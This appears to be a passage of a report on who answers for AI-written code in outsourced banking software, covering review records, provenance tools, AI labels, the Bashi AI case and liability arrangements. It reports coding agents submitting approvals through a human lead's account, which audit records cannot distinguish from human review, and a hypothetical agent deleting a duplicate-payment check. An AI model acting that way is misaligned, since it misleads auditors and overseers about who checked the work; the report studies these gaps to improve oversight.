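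It does describe how the project dealt with missing context. Because of European banking rules, the on-site developers were responsible for the quality of all the code and had to approve everything written off-site. At least one off-site team also reviewed its own work before submitting it. The vendor had experience of similar projects, but its developers struggled with the business rules because insurance worked very differently in the client's country.

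In 2013 the journal publisher PLOS and the software organisation Mozilla asked developers to review code that scientists had written for published research. According to *PLOS/Mozilla Scientific Code Review Pilot* (2013), the reviewers could work out what the code did and whether it was efficient, but none felt able to judge whether it implemented the science properly, because they lacked the expertise and had no contact with the scientists. The vendor's reviewers would be in much the same position if they never spoke to anyone at the bank.

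Reviewers within a company can also lack context. Aðalsteinsson and colleagues found that WirelessCar's own developers often had too little information when they reviewed changes. Developers surveyed for *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) said that reviewers overlook security weaknesses partly because they are unfamiliar with an application's design and business area. Outsourcing probably makes this worse, but nobody appears to have measured by how much. *DeputyDev* (2025) calls it impractical to give reviews to outside parties because they would lack the necessary understanding. The paper offers no measurements to support this, and it presents an AI review tool that gathers such context automatically.

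Yang and colleagues recommend giving review agents written knowledge about the project, which would help human reviewers too. But someone has to write that knowledge down first. The bank's staff would have to explain that payments get resent, and they might think it too obvious to mention.

It may be easier to ask for the missing explanation with each change. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about agent-written pull requests. Most did not object to AI authorship itself. They wanted a limited change, a project-specific reason for it, evidence beyond passing automated checks, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. Under a rule like this, someone at the subcontractor would have had to explain why the slow comparison was safe to remove. But the agent could easily have written a plausible explanation, so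 the reviewer would still have needed someone at the bank to confirm it.

On the insurance project, one of the vendor's developers gained that knowledge of how the business worked more slowly, by working on site with the client's team. The developer spent about 60 per cent of the time writing code.

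## What can the records prove about who checked the code?

If the bank traced its duplicate payments back to the agent's change, it would probably find an approval. GitHub and similar platforms store four facts about an approval, so an investigator would have to look elsewhere for almost everything else.

| What the platform stores | In the bank's case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The account of an engineer at the subcontractor | Whether the engineer or an agent used the account |
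| Revision (the exact version of the code) | The version without the duplicate check | How much of it the reviewer read, and whether they knew what the deleted lines were for |
| State | "Approved" | The reasons, and any conditions |
| Time | The afternoon of 2 February | How long the reviewer spent |

Farrag and Saber found that GitHub's organisation-wide audit log holds even less, because it records that someone submitted a review but not whether they approved the change.

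### Bashi AI's approvals

These gaps matter to anyone who relies on separation of duties, the principle that nobody should both make a change and approve it. At a bank, the clerk who enters a large payment can't also release it, so a mistake or fraud has to get past two people. Software companies usually apply the principle by requiring approval from someone other than the author. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined how well that works when agents use people's accounts.

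Manji is the technical lead at Bashi AI, a London startup whose software analyses borrowers' financial documents for credit funds. Prospective clients wanted to know how the company protected those documents, so Bashi AI was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an independent accountant examines a company's controls over security and related matters. SOC 2 calls for companies to authorise, test, approve and implement changes in a controlled way. A second reviewer is not required, but Bashi AI chose to use approvals from people other than a change's author as its evidence.

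The engineering team consisted of its lead, Manji, and two engineers, all of whom used coding agents. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once, mostly through the lead's GitHub account. One session reviewed the engineers' pull requests and, because no agent had its own account, submitted approvals through that account.

Between 21 July and 16 October 2026, the team merged 786 pull requests. Of these, 229 carried an explicit sign that an agent had taken part. Manji inferred the same for another 428 because they came from the lead's account, where agents opened nearly all the pull requests. Manji then used GitHub's records to test each merge against two conditions:

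1. An account other than the author's had approved the final revision before the merge, and no later review or cancellation had replaced that approval.
2. The required test had passed on that same revision before the merge, counting only the latest run that had started by then.

The exact revision matters because a reviewer who approves a change hasn't seen any code an agent adds later. In the last 19 days of the study, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals because the code had changed after the reviewer approved it.

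Some merges fell outside the rule, mostly early in the project. From 3 October, all 263 merges into the main branch, excluding routine bot updates, met both conditions. But for 71 of them (27 per cent), an agent had submitted the only valid approval through the lead's account. In 57 of those 71 cases, the change also showed signs of an agent's work. An auditor looking at GitHub would have seen an engineer's change and the lead's approval, the same record that a review between two people would leave.

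Manji could tell the difference only by matching GitHub's records to saved transcripts of the agents' sessions. In the last 19 days, the lead's account approved 86 pull requests from the engineers, and an agent submitted every approval. Manji decided some of them and had a session pass the decision on, but left others to sessions with instructions to look hard for faults. Neither Manji nor GitHub recorded who decided each one, so nobody can now sort the 71. By the end of the study, 43 of them had reached the live product.

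### What the engineers said

The other 192 merges rested on the two engineers' approvals, which didn't necessarily involve more human review. Manji had no transcripts from their computers, so instead asked each of them five questions. One engineer rated how far they read and understood every changed line at 3 out of 5, and the other at 4. The engineer who answered 3 has review agents read the code, run the tests and draft the review, then checks their findings and decides what to post. That engineer answered 2 out of 5 for knowing whether a colleague or an agent had prepared a change.

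Both found review most useful when they tested a change against something outside the changed lines. One reran a test that had passed in the automated checks, and it failed in three of five runs. The bank's deletion needed this kind of review.

The same engineer approved two changes on condition that someone fix a figure that could wrongly pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged before anyone fixed the figure.

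### How far the Bashi AI result carries

Bashi AI is one small firm, and the study covers only two weeks with the rule in full force. Manji directed the agents and chose which incidents to record. Manji also manages the two engineers, which may have made them less critical. Claude helped with the analysis and the writing, although Manji checked every figure. No auditor has assessed the evidence yet.

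The 27 per cent figure therefore can't be taken as a typical rate. These limits matter much less for the finding that GitHub stores the same record whether a person or an agent submits the approval, since any other team could check that in a few minutes. Bashi AI also wrote its own product, so applying the finding to outsourced work is an inference. But a subcontractor that lets agents use its engineers' accounts will produce the same kind of record.

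Some rules on separation of duties also bar the engineer who gave the agent its task from checking the code. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) deals with software written under a quality standard for nuclear facilities, which requires someone other than the originator to verify the work. The paper treats the person who directs the agent as the author, however much of the code the agent produced.

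### Signed builds and component lists

A provenance record is evidence of where a piece of code came from and what happened to it on the way. The simplest kind is a digital signature, which was valid on the altered SolarWinds update too. Three newer systems cover more of the process:

- SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a graded set of requirements for producing software. A build system that follows it issues a statement of which source code it used and how it turned that source into the finished program.
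- With in-toto, a project defines the steps its software must go through and who may carry out each one. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the files that went in and came out, so a customer can check that nobody skipped a step or swapped a file in between.
- Sigstore ties a signature to an identity, such as an email account, and enters it in a public log. Software makers then don't have to guard a secret key for years.

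All three can establish that a step ran and which identity ran it, but none establishes that a person reviewed the change, as Farrag and Saber point out. A project could make review one of its in-toto steps. The bank would then know that the reviewer's key had been used to sign, but if an agent could use the key, the bank would have the same problem as Bashi AI's auditor. A draft of SLSA's rules for source code calls for two trusted people to agree to changes to protected branches, according to Manji. However, a platform that enforces such a rule by counting approvals establishes only how many accounts approved the change.

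A software bill of materials lists the components in a program, usually with their versions and suppliers. If researchers find a flaw in an open-source library, the bank can search the list to see whether its payments software contains that library. The list would not have helped with the deletion, because the agent removed lines from the subcontractor's own module and the components stayed the same.

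### Tracing code to a prompt or a source

*Tracybot* (2026) compares several newer tools that trace generated code back to the request behind it. Git AI and Cursor Blame record which lines an agent wrote and link them to the session that produced them, while PromptTrace links each line to a single prompt. The Tracybot tool is meant to preserve the decisions behind the code, and it keeps a history for each line so that later edits don't hide the earlier reasoning.

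With such a tool, the bank might learn that the engineer had asked for faster payments and that nobody had mentioned duplicates. That would help in a dispute over who gave which instructions. But a record attached to lines of code is hard to use when the agent's mistake was to delete lines. PromptTrace might work better here, because it also links each prompt to the whole set of changes it produced. Even a complete record of prompts would not show whether anyone understood the result.

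Other researchers look for the code's origin in existing software. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a system that retrieves the 100 closest matches to a generated snippet from the code in its training set and then ranks them again by similarity. A company can use the result to credit the original authors and check their licences, but the result contains no information about review.

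*On Automated and Explainable Provenance of AI-Generated Code* (Velasco, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2026) treats provenance as a traceability problem, which means linking related items, such as a requirement and the code that meets it. According to Farrag and Saber, the paper does not map which checking duties apply at each step of the work.

### Labels on AI-written code

Coding agents can also label their own work. When an agent saves a set of changes, called a commit, it often adds a line to the commit message naming itself as co-author. Less often, it is listed as the author, and some agents add a line such as "Generated by: Claude", according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026).

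Such a label is weak evidence that an agent took part, because anyone can type one. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) notes that Git, the system that stores the code's history, does not authenticate these labels. They can also disappear when a team combines several commits into one during a merge.

A missing label is even weaker evidence that a person wrote the code. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a mathematical proof for which language models generated all the code, yet only 28 per cent of the project's 2,778 commits named an agent. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) reports signs of AI on 8.4 per cent of 23,237 public pull requests and treats that figure as a minimum. The share was 69 per cent in one project, which may reflect a habit of labelling as much as heavier use of AI.

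Labels can still help a reviewer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a laboratory study in which 28 developers were unreliable at recognising machine-generated code. When they knew that a machine had written the code, they searched and verified more and repaired it better. The study used short fragments of code, and a label probably has less effect once it appears on nearly every change. The Bashi AI engineer who uses review agents said knowing who had prepared a change made no difference to the review.

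The Linux kernel project, which develops the core of the Linux operating system, tried labelling AI-assisted code in 2026 and then stopped. Its rules at first asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the agent and model version. Corbet (2026), a kernel developer, recalled on the project's mailing list that the line would let maintainers find the commits a particular model had touched if a court ruled against that model over copyright, or if it turned out to favour certain security flaws.

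In July, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated a proposal to shorten the label to "LLM", arguing that model names gave software companies free advertising and added little useful information. At least one maintainer was already removing the labels. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that by October only about 10 per cent of 18,533 recent commits carried one, although developers believed AI use was much wider. Many contributors did not know about the rule, and others ignored it on purpose.

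Under the current rules, in the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, contributors are no longer asked for the label. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution. Agents may not add the "Signed-off-by" line, which contributors use to certify that they have the right to submit the code. The line identifies a person who answers for the change, but a contributor can add it without having read the code.

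Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a change. According to a news report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), they suggested putting this in the cover letter, the message that introduces the change to reviewers, and not in the permanent changelog. LPAR objects that nobody will then be able to tell readily whether AI-generated code caused a serious defect. The arrangement helps reviewers more than it helps people who investigate defects later. If a model update made agents start deleting slow checks, the bank would need to find every change the new version had made, which would require a lasting record of the model used.

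Another project, picoclaw, asks contributors about checking as well as the code's origin. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) reports that contributors must choose one of three levels of AI involvement. Those who choose "Fully AI-generated" also declare that they have reviewed and validated the code. This is closer to what the bank needs, although the bank still has only the contributor's word that the review happened.

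### What reaches the client

The bank cannot use review records that stay with the subcontractor, however good they are. Git stores code changes and commit messages, but the code-hosting platform keeps approvals and review comments in its own database, so copying the repository does not copy them. The bank's evidence therefore depends on what the contracts entitle it to receive.

| Record | Bank receives only the finished files | Bank also receives the Git history | Bank can also log in to the subcontractor's platform |
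|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and component list | If the vendor supplies them | If the vendor supplies them | If the vendor supplies them |
| Changed lines and their descriptions | No | Yes, though a merge may have combined them | Yes |
| AI labels | No | Those that survived the merge | Usually all that engineers and agents added |
| Approvals, review comments and test results | No | No | Yes, for as long as the platform keeps them |
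| Session transcripts | No | No | No, unless someone uploaded them |
| Name of the model | No | Only if a label includes it | Only if a label or comment includes it |

The vendor may lose more of this information when it assembles the release. If it copies each finished module into its own repository as a single commit, even the vendor's complete history would show the bank only that a new version of the module had arrived.

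Evidence also disappears over time. Manji reports that Claude Code deletes session transcripts after about 30 days. If the subcontractor's agent did the same, the transcript from 2 February would have been deleted by early March, almost seven weeks before the first connection dropped on 20 April. GitHub's settings page shows only the current approval rules, so the bank might not be able to tell which rules applied in February.

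### The minimum for reconstructing a decision

To find out how the duplicate check came to disappear, the bank would need answers to six questions.

| Question | Minimum record | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Which change caused the failure? | The old and new lines, with a signed link between the release and the revision | The code's history may reveal the vendor's methods |
| Why did someone make it? | The original request and the description of the change | The request may mention other clients |
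| Who decided to accept it? | An approval from an identity that no agent can use, with a note of what the approver checked | It takes the approver's time |
| What tests did it pass? | Results for the exact revision, and the tests as they stood that day | The vendor has to store old versions |
| What wrote it? | The agent, the model and its version | The vendor may regard its choice of tools as a secret |
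| Did it follow the normal route? | The approval rules in force and any exceptions | Details of the controls could help an attacker |

Session transcripts would help, but they are not on this list. They can contain passwords, confidential data and code from other projects, and Bashi AI will not publish its own because of client confidentiality. *Bridging the Gap* also warns that raw logs pile up quickly, but its alternative, AI-written summaries, shortened or obscured what the agent had decided. A reasonable compromise is for the subcontractor to keep the transcripts for at least as long as the bank can make a claim, and to open the relevant ones only after a failure.

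The model's name can be sensitive too. In an exchange quoted by Chehab (2026), the kernel developer Theodore Ts'o pointed out that some developers use unreleased products whose names are not public. The subcontractor could instead give each model version a fixed code name. The bank could then find every change from the same version without learning which company made the model.

Most of the platform's records take little effort to collect. Manji's test of all 786 pull requests took roughly a thousand automated requests to GitHub. The approver's notes would take more work. If each took five minutes, notes for the subcontractor's 200 weekly changes would take almost 17 hours, more than half of the 30 hours its reviewers have. If only 20 of those changes touched the code that sends payments, notes for just those 20 would take an hour and 40 minutes. The subcontractor should decide which changes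 need notes by the files they touch. The deletion would then have needed a note, even though its description called it a speed improvement.

An agent could also write a convincing note. Manji warns that a record of a decision is not independent evidence if the agent can write it, and recommends a channel that agents can't use. A person with such a channel could still paste in an agent's text, so the bank should give more weight to evidence it can reproduce. If the note recorded that the approver had sent the same payment twice, and the test was attached, the bank could run the test. It would then know whether the software stopped the second payment, regardless of who wrote the test, but not whether the approver had understood the rest of the change.

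## Which arrangements would make someone answerable?

Records can tell the bank how its duplicate check disappeared, but they don't give anyone the power to stop the next faulty change or the money to pay for it. Contracts, regulators and researchers offer at least six arrangements that might. Four questions help to compare them:

- Authority: can this party stop the change or the release?
- Capacity: does it have the time and knowledge to judge the code?
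- Evidence: does it hold records of what it checked?
- Means to pay: could it cover a serious loss?

An arrangement works best when one party has authority, capacity, evidence and money. Romanchuk and Bondar use the first two to define a responsibility vacuum. Evidence matters because without it nobody can enforce a promise to check the code. Money matters because if the responsible company can't pay, the bank bears the loss.

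### What a company can hand over

*Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) offers a theory of when responsibility can move with the work. It separates the interface boundary, where people start tasks and send them to tools, from the accountability boundary, where evidence, review, sign-off and responsibility sit. A company can give a task to an outside agent and still have to defend the result.

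They expect two things to decide what happens. Verification cost is what it takes to find out whether an output is correct and defensible. Responsibility transferability is how far a contract, a profession's rules or normal practice allow responsibility to pass to someone else. Together these lead to three strategies:

- Buy the work in as a component when it is cheap to check and responsibility can move. Extracting data from standard documents is an example.
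- Keep evidence, review and sign-off under one's own control when checking is costly or responsibility can't move, as with an audit opinion.
- Split the work when it contains both kinds. A company might buy risk scores for its suppliers but approve the suppliers itself.

The bank's payments code belongs in the middle group. Judging a change requires knowledge that nobody wrote down, and the bank keeps its duties to customers and regulators. Hydari and Muzaffar would therefore expect the bank to let others write the code but keep control of the evidence and the sign-off. Instead, the bank left the evidence with the subcontractor.

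They predict that such a mismatch produces "rule debt", which builds up when business rules move into prompts and agent instructions that nobody owns, tests or versions. A line telling the subcontractor's agent to treat speed improvements as low-risk would be one such rule.

Nobody has tested the theory, and none of its six illustrations concerns software. It may also fit code less well than audits or medical advice, because a good test, such as sending the same payment twice, can greatly reduce the work needed to judge code. Hydari and Muzaffar allow for this and expect work to move between strategies as checking gets easier.

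### Who counts as the deployer

Singapore's government starts with the organisation that deploys an AI agent. Its digital ministry, MDDI, launched guidance for these organisations in January 2026 (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The country's media and technology regulator, IMDA, revised the guidance in May after feedback from more than 60 companies, and the current version is its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

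Under this guidance, the organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee those agents remain accountable for what the agents do. A minister, Jasmin Lau, told Parliament in November that "Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us", according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). Under the guidance, organisations should also settle in their contracts what each supplier owes, for example on security and performance, and reconsider using the agent if gaps remain.

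In the bank's chain, the deployer is again the subcontractor, which has authority over the merge but lacks sufficient capacity and means to pay. IMDA wrote its guidance mainly for organisations that use agents, and the bank only receives code that an agent wrote, so it would need contract terms to extend the same duties up the chain. The guidance may change. CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reports that the government was reviewing its frameworks in October to account for more autonomous agents.

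### The vendor answers for everything it delivers

If the vendor answers for the subcontractor's and the agent's work as its own, the bank can claim against one company and doesn't have to prove who made the mistake. Many outsourcing contracts already work this way, up to the liability cap, and clients' lawyers want the same for AI-written code.

The vendor will charge for the risk and must also pay for the reviews. At the $200 per review assumed earlier, carefully reviewing all 200 weekly changes would cost about $2.1 million a year, three and a half times the subcontractor's fee.

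TSB's supplier, Sabis, had this duty for 85 subcontractors and still passed their expectations on to TSB as assurance. Liability gave Sabis a reason to check, but the arrangement didn't force it to collect evidence.

Auditors of corporate groups have rules about who answers for work done by other firms. When a group has subsidiaries in several countries, other firms often audit them, but a lead auditor gives the opinion on the whole group. Under the international standard, ISA 600, the lead partner is responsible for directing and supervising those firms and reviewing their work. The lead auditor must decide whether their evidence is good enough and whether to read more of their working papers. If it can't get enough evidence, it may have to qualify its opinion or refuse to give one. Its report doesn't mention the other firms unless the law requires it, so it can't shift the blame to them.

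American rules also allow the lead auditor to divide responsibility with another firm by stating in its report that the other firm audited part of the group and how large that part is.

A vendor that followed the international rule would read some of the subcontractor's review records before each delivery and hold back the release if it couldn't get them. Under the American alternative, the vendor would tell the bank, before the bank accepted the release, that only the subcontractor had reviewed the payments module.

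The comparison with auditing fails in three ways. Auditors follow common standards, so a lead auditor knows roughly what a careful local audit contains, but no such standard exists for reviewing an agent's code. Auditors can also give less attention to small amounts, whereas deleting a few lines of code can cause a software project's largest loss. Finally, the lead auditor is independent of the company it audits, while the vendor would be judging work it is paid to deliver.

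### A named person accepts each release

Some organisations are starting to link AI agents to those who answer for them. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity and linking it to a supervising agent, a person or a department. AsiaOne reports that GovTech, Singapore's public-sector technology agency, is building an internal register of the government's agents and the officers responsible for them.

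PwC Singapore divides responsibility for a system that drafts internal reports. One person answers for whether the use is appropriate, a risk team advises on controls, developers maintain the system, and subject specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it. That division suits the bank's case because no single engineer there knew both the code and the payments business.

In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 42 per cent of reviewers said that before reviewing AI-written code in detail, they looked for evidence that a known person would maintain it.

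Aircraft maintenance has a stricter arrangement. Under European rules, an aircraft can return to service after maintenance only when an authorised person signs a release certificate on behalf of the maintenance organisation. The signer must first verify that staff did the ordered work properly, and there must be no known fault that endangers the flight. Signers need at least six months of relevant experience in any two-year period. After critical tasks, the organisation must also check for errors, for example through an inspection by a qualified person who took no part in the work.

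American airlines can hire contractors for maintenance but remain primarily responsible for keeping their aircraft fit to fly. The person who did the work can't also carry out the inspections that the rules require. Under that rule, the engineer who gave the agent its task could not have been the only reviewer of the deletion.

A mechanic, however, usually restores an aircraft to an approved design and can check the result against a manual. The agent's change altered the design, and the bank's module had no manual explaining the duplicate check. Approving a modification to an aircraft would be a closer comparison. The person who signs off on aircraft work can also point to a regulator when a manager presses for a signature, while an engineer at a small subcontractor generally has no regulator to point to.

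No individual could pay the bank's $9 million, so the signature has to bind the employer. The signer also needs enough time to review the code and the right to refuse to sign, or they become the moral crumple zone described earlier.

IMDA suggests monitoring how often people reject or modify an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A very low rejection rate may mean that reviewers approve everything or that the agent does good work, so an auditor would have to examine some approved changes to tell the difference.

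### The client tests the release itself

The bank can refuse a release, knows its own business and can keep its own test results. It also bears whatever loss it can't recover, which gives it a strong reason to check the work. The insurance project described earlier used a stricter version, in which developers on site approved all the code that came from elsewhere.

To test the vendor's code itself, the bank has to pay for skills it may have outsourced to save money. Its tests also cover only what its staff think of. The vendor may check less carefully because the bank is testing too, or may argue after a failure that the bank should have found the fault. A contract can prevent that argument by stating that the bank's tests don't reduce the vendor's liability, but it can't make the vendor's staff check more carefully.

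### An outside assessor certifies the work

Certification could make it cheaper for the bank to rely on someone else's code. Hydari and Muzaffar argue that certificates, warranties and insurance can let a customer buy work as a component even when it is hard to check.

Singapore has begun to accredit firms that test AI applications. The first five include PwC Singapore and Resaro, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). Each went through technical, operational and financial evaluation. The accreditation lasts one year and recognises particular testing skills, so it doesn't qualify a firm to test every kind of AI system.

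This scheme certifies testers, who then examine AI applications. The testers might conclude that the subcontractor's agent is generally reliable without seeing the bank's module. An assessor of delivered code would have to sample merged changes, rerun their tests and find out who actually approved them.

An annual certificate would also give little information about most of the roughly 10,400 changes the subcontractor makes each year. The assessor can stop a release only if the contract makes acceptance depend on the assessor's findings. If the subcontractor chooses and pays the assessor, it may prefer a lenient one.

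### One owner for a batch or a whole system

Romanchuk and Bondar see three ways out of a responsibility vacuum:

- Limit the number of changes to what people can verify. The subcontractor would merge about 40 a week instead of 200 and lose most of the speed it bought the agent for.
- Give someone responsibility for the results of a batch or a system. The organisation needs a new role and has to accept that nobody will understand every change.
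- Let the automated system decide, and treat any failure as the organisation's liability. Romanchuk and Bondar concede that the law for this is largely undeveloped.

An owner of the payments module could stop a release, read a sample of changes and decide which parts agents may touch. The owner could also add safeguards that don't depend on reviewing individual changes. Romanchuk and Bondar mention high-frequency trading, where regulators introduced circuit breakers after automated systems had begun to act faster than people could oversee them. An automatic hold on repeated payments would give the bank similar protection.

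The closest real-world example in IMDA's guidance comes from Dayos, which sells business automation. Its agent resolves about 60 per cent of internal IT requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. A designated reviewer checks a sample of these every two weeks. Dayos lets the agent work this way only where it can reverse a mistake, and the bank may not be able to reverse a payment.

Making one person the owner of a whole system fails when the owner has no budget for reviewers or can't delay a release, because they then answer for more code with no more control over it. The role also leaves open which company should employ the owner. In the bank's chain, the vendor is the natural choice because it assembles the release and has the contract with the bank.

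### Tool and model providers share liability

Reed and colleagues propose that responsibility should follow knowledge and control. Under that rule, AI model providers would take on some duties. A provider could accept a higher liability cap, warn customers before a model changes, or guarantee a specific behaviour, such as flagging every deleted safety check.

Full cover would be very expensive. If careful review prevents one $9 million failure in every 10,000 changes, as assumed earlier, a subcontractor that merged all its changes unread could expect roughly one such failure a year. Even 5 per cent of that loss would cost the provider $450,000, more than 11 times the annual subscription. The provider would probably cover only changes that a person had reviewed, and the outcome of a dispute would then depend on whether that review had happened.

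Narrow promises look more realistic. Providers already cover some copyright claims, which shows they will take on a defined risk. A similar promise would suit a fault that recurs across many customers.

### How the six compare

| Arrangement | Authority | Capacity to check | Evidence | Means to pay | Tried or proposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor answers for everything | Yes, over the delivery | Partly, as it lacks the bank's knowledge | Only if the subcontractor shares its records | Up to its cap | Tried in ordinary outsourcing |
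| Named person accepts the release | Yes, with a right to refuse | Only if the workload allows | Yes, if the person records the checks | No, the employer must pay | Tried in aviation, proposed for agents' code |
| Client tests the release | Yes, over live use | Yes for behaviour, less so for code | Yes | Bears its own loss | Tried |
| Outside assessor | Only if the contract grants it | For the tests in its remit | Yes, for its sample | Limited | Tried for AI applications, proposed for delivered code |
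| Owner of a batch or system | Yes, with a right to stop releases | For samples and whole-system tests | Yes, for those checks | Only through the employer | Proposed for agents' code |
| Providers share liability | Over the tool and the model | For general patterns, not the module | Partial | Often the most | Proposed for defects |

The vendor comes closest to passing all four tests, but it needs the subcontractor's records, the bank's knowledge, and a way to choose which changes people will read.

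### Reading the riskiest changes first

Many reviewers favour sorting changes by risk. Rahman and colleagues asked practitioners which team rule they would change and analysed 171 answers. In a third of these, practitioners asked for evidence suited to the type of change, such as a rollback plan for a database migration. In another 15 per cent, they wanted sensitive changes sent to the right expert or stakeholder.

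The same survey suggests that most reviewers would have questioned the bank's deletion. When asked about performance changes that had passed all automated checks, only 12 per cent of respondents said they were likely to accept an AI-written one without further explanation, compared with 23 per cent for a human-written one. Respondents were predicting their own behaviour. The question about AI-written changes also always came second and referred specifically to human explanation, so the gap probably overstates the effect of AI authorship.

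Some companies already sort an agent's actions by risk. Dayos scored each type of IT request by how much harm a mistake could do, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent may diagnose medium-risk problems but needs an engineer's approval to act, and it has no part in changes to live systems. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files freely but by default needs permission to edit them. It can also ask before running a suspicious command, even if the user has allowed a similar one.

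CodeBuddy's defaults depend mainly on the kind of action, so editing a help page and editing the duplicate check would need the same permission. Organisations can set stricter rules for a whole project. For the bank, the label could depend on which files a change touches, as the rule for approvers' notes does.

Suppose 30 of the subcontractor's 200 weekly changes are high-risk. At 45 minutes each, careful review of those changes takes 22.5 of the 30 available hours. The remaining 7.5 hours are enough to review ten of the other 170 changes, and the team should choose those ten at random. No person would read the other 160, although a review agent could examine them.

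The result depends heavily on the labels. The table assumes that careful review catches 70 per cent of faults and that any mislabelled faults are spread evenly over the low-risk changes.

| Share of serious faults in changes labelled high-risk | Share of serious faults that reviewers catch |
|---|---|
| 90% | 63% |
| 50% | 37% |
| 15%, no better than random labels | 14% |
| 0% | 4% |

With good labels, reviewers catch more than four times as many serious faults in the same 30 hours as they would by reading 40 changes at random. But if the bank's deletion were labelled low-risk, they would have about a 4 per cent chance of catching it, compared with 14 per cent without labels. The assumption that careful review catches 70 per cent of faults is also generous. If it catches only half, the share of serious faults caught with good labels falls to 45 per cent.

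The random sample is more useful for testing the labels than for catching faults. If one low-risk change in 20 has the wrong label, ten random checks in a week have about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one mislabelled change. Over four weeks the chance rises to 87 per cent. The reviewers still have to recognise the mistake, and they may need the bank's help to do so.

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) proposes, but doesn't test, a workflow that could use what the sample reveals. AI would help at each of five stages, from preparing a pull request to looking back on its review, and people would keep the key decisions. Lessons from one review would carry over to later ones, so a mislabelled change could lead the team to correct its list of sensitive files.

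### A worked arrangement for the bank

The table combines the vendor's liability with a named release owner, risk-based review and the bank's own tests. Nobody appears to have tried the whole combination on outsourced, AI-written code, so the last column shows which parts are established and which are proposals.

| Step | Who acts | Who checks | Who answers | Record | Tried or proposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
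| Request | Bank's payments manager | Vendor's module owner asks which rules must survive | Bank, for the rules it states | Request and list of rules | Written requests tried, list of rules proposed |
| Risk label | Software labels the change by the files it touches | Module owner, using the random sample | Vendor | Label and the list of sensitive files | Sorting by risk tried in IT support, this version proposed |
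| Writing | Subcontractor's engineer and the agent | Automated tests and a review agent | Subcontractor, to the vendor | Code, test results and model version | Tried, mostly outside outsourcing |
| Review and merge | Subcontractor's engineer | For high-risk changes, a second engineer who can question the bank | Subcontractor, to the vendor | Approval that no agent can submit, with a note of the checks | Second reviewer tried, agent-proof approval proposed |
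| Release | Vendor's named release owner | Vendor's testers, who also sample the review records | Vendor, to the bank | Signed release and a list of changes nobody read | Sign-off tried in aviation, the list proposed |
| Acceptance | Bank's named manager | Bank's testers send the same payment twice | Vendor, for hidden faults | Tests that either side can rerun | Client testing tried, liability for hidden faults depends on negotiation |
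| Live use | Bank | Automatic hold on repeated payments | Bank, to its customers | Payment log and alerts | Proposed for this case |
| Refund | Bank | Bank's complaints staff | Bank, to its customers | Refund record | Required by law |
| Repair | Vendor and subcontractor | Bank reruns the failed test | Vendor, up to its cap | Cause of the fault and a search for similar changes | Repair duty tried, search by model version proposed |

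Careful review of 40 changes a week would cost about $416,000 a year, more than two-thirds of what the subcontractor earns from the vendor. The contract should therefore make review a separate paid item and exclude those hours from any productivity target. If reviewers must also spend five minutes writing a note for each high-risk approval, the 30 high-risk changes take 25 hours, leaving time to sample only six others.

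The arrangement doesn't change the vendor's liability cap, so the bank would still bear $3 million of the loss. The two companies could agree on a higher cap for payments code, or the vendor could buy insurance that expressly covers AI-written work.

Under this arrangement, the agent's change of 2 February would have gone to a second engineer because it touched a sensitive file, and that engineer could have asked the bank why the module compared recent payments. If the list of sensitive files had left that one out, the bank's own test would still have exposed the fault by sending a payment twice. If nobody at the bank had thought of that test, the automatic hold might have stopped most of the second payments in April, but designing the hold takes the same knowledge as writing the test.
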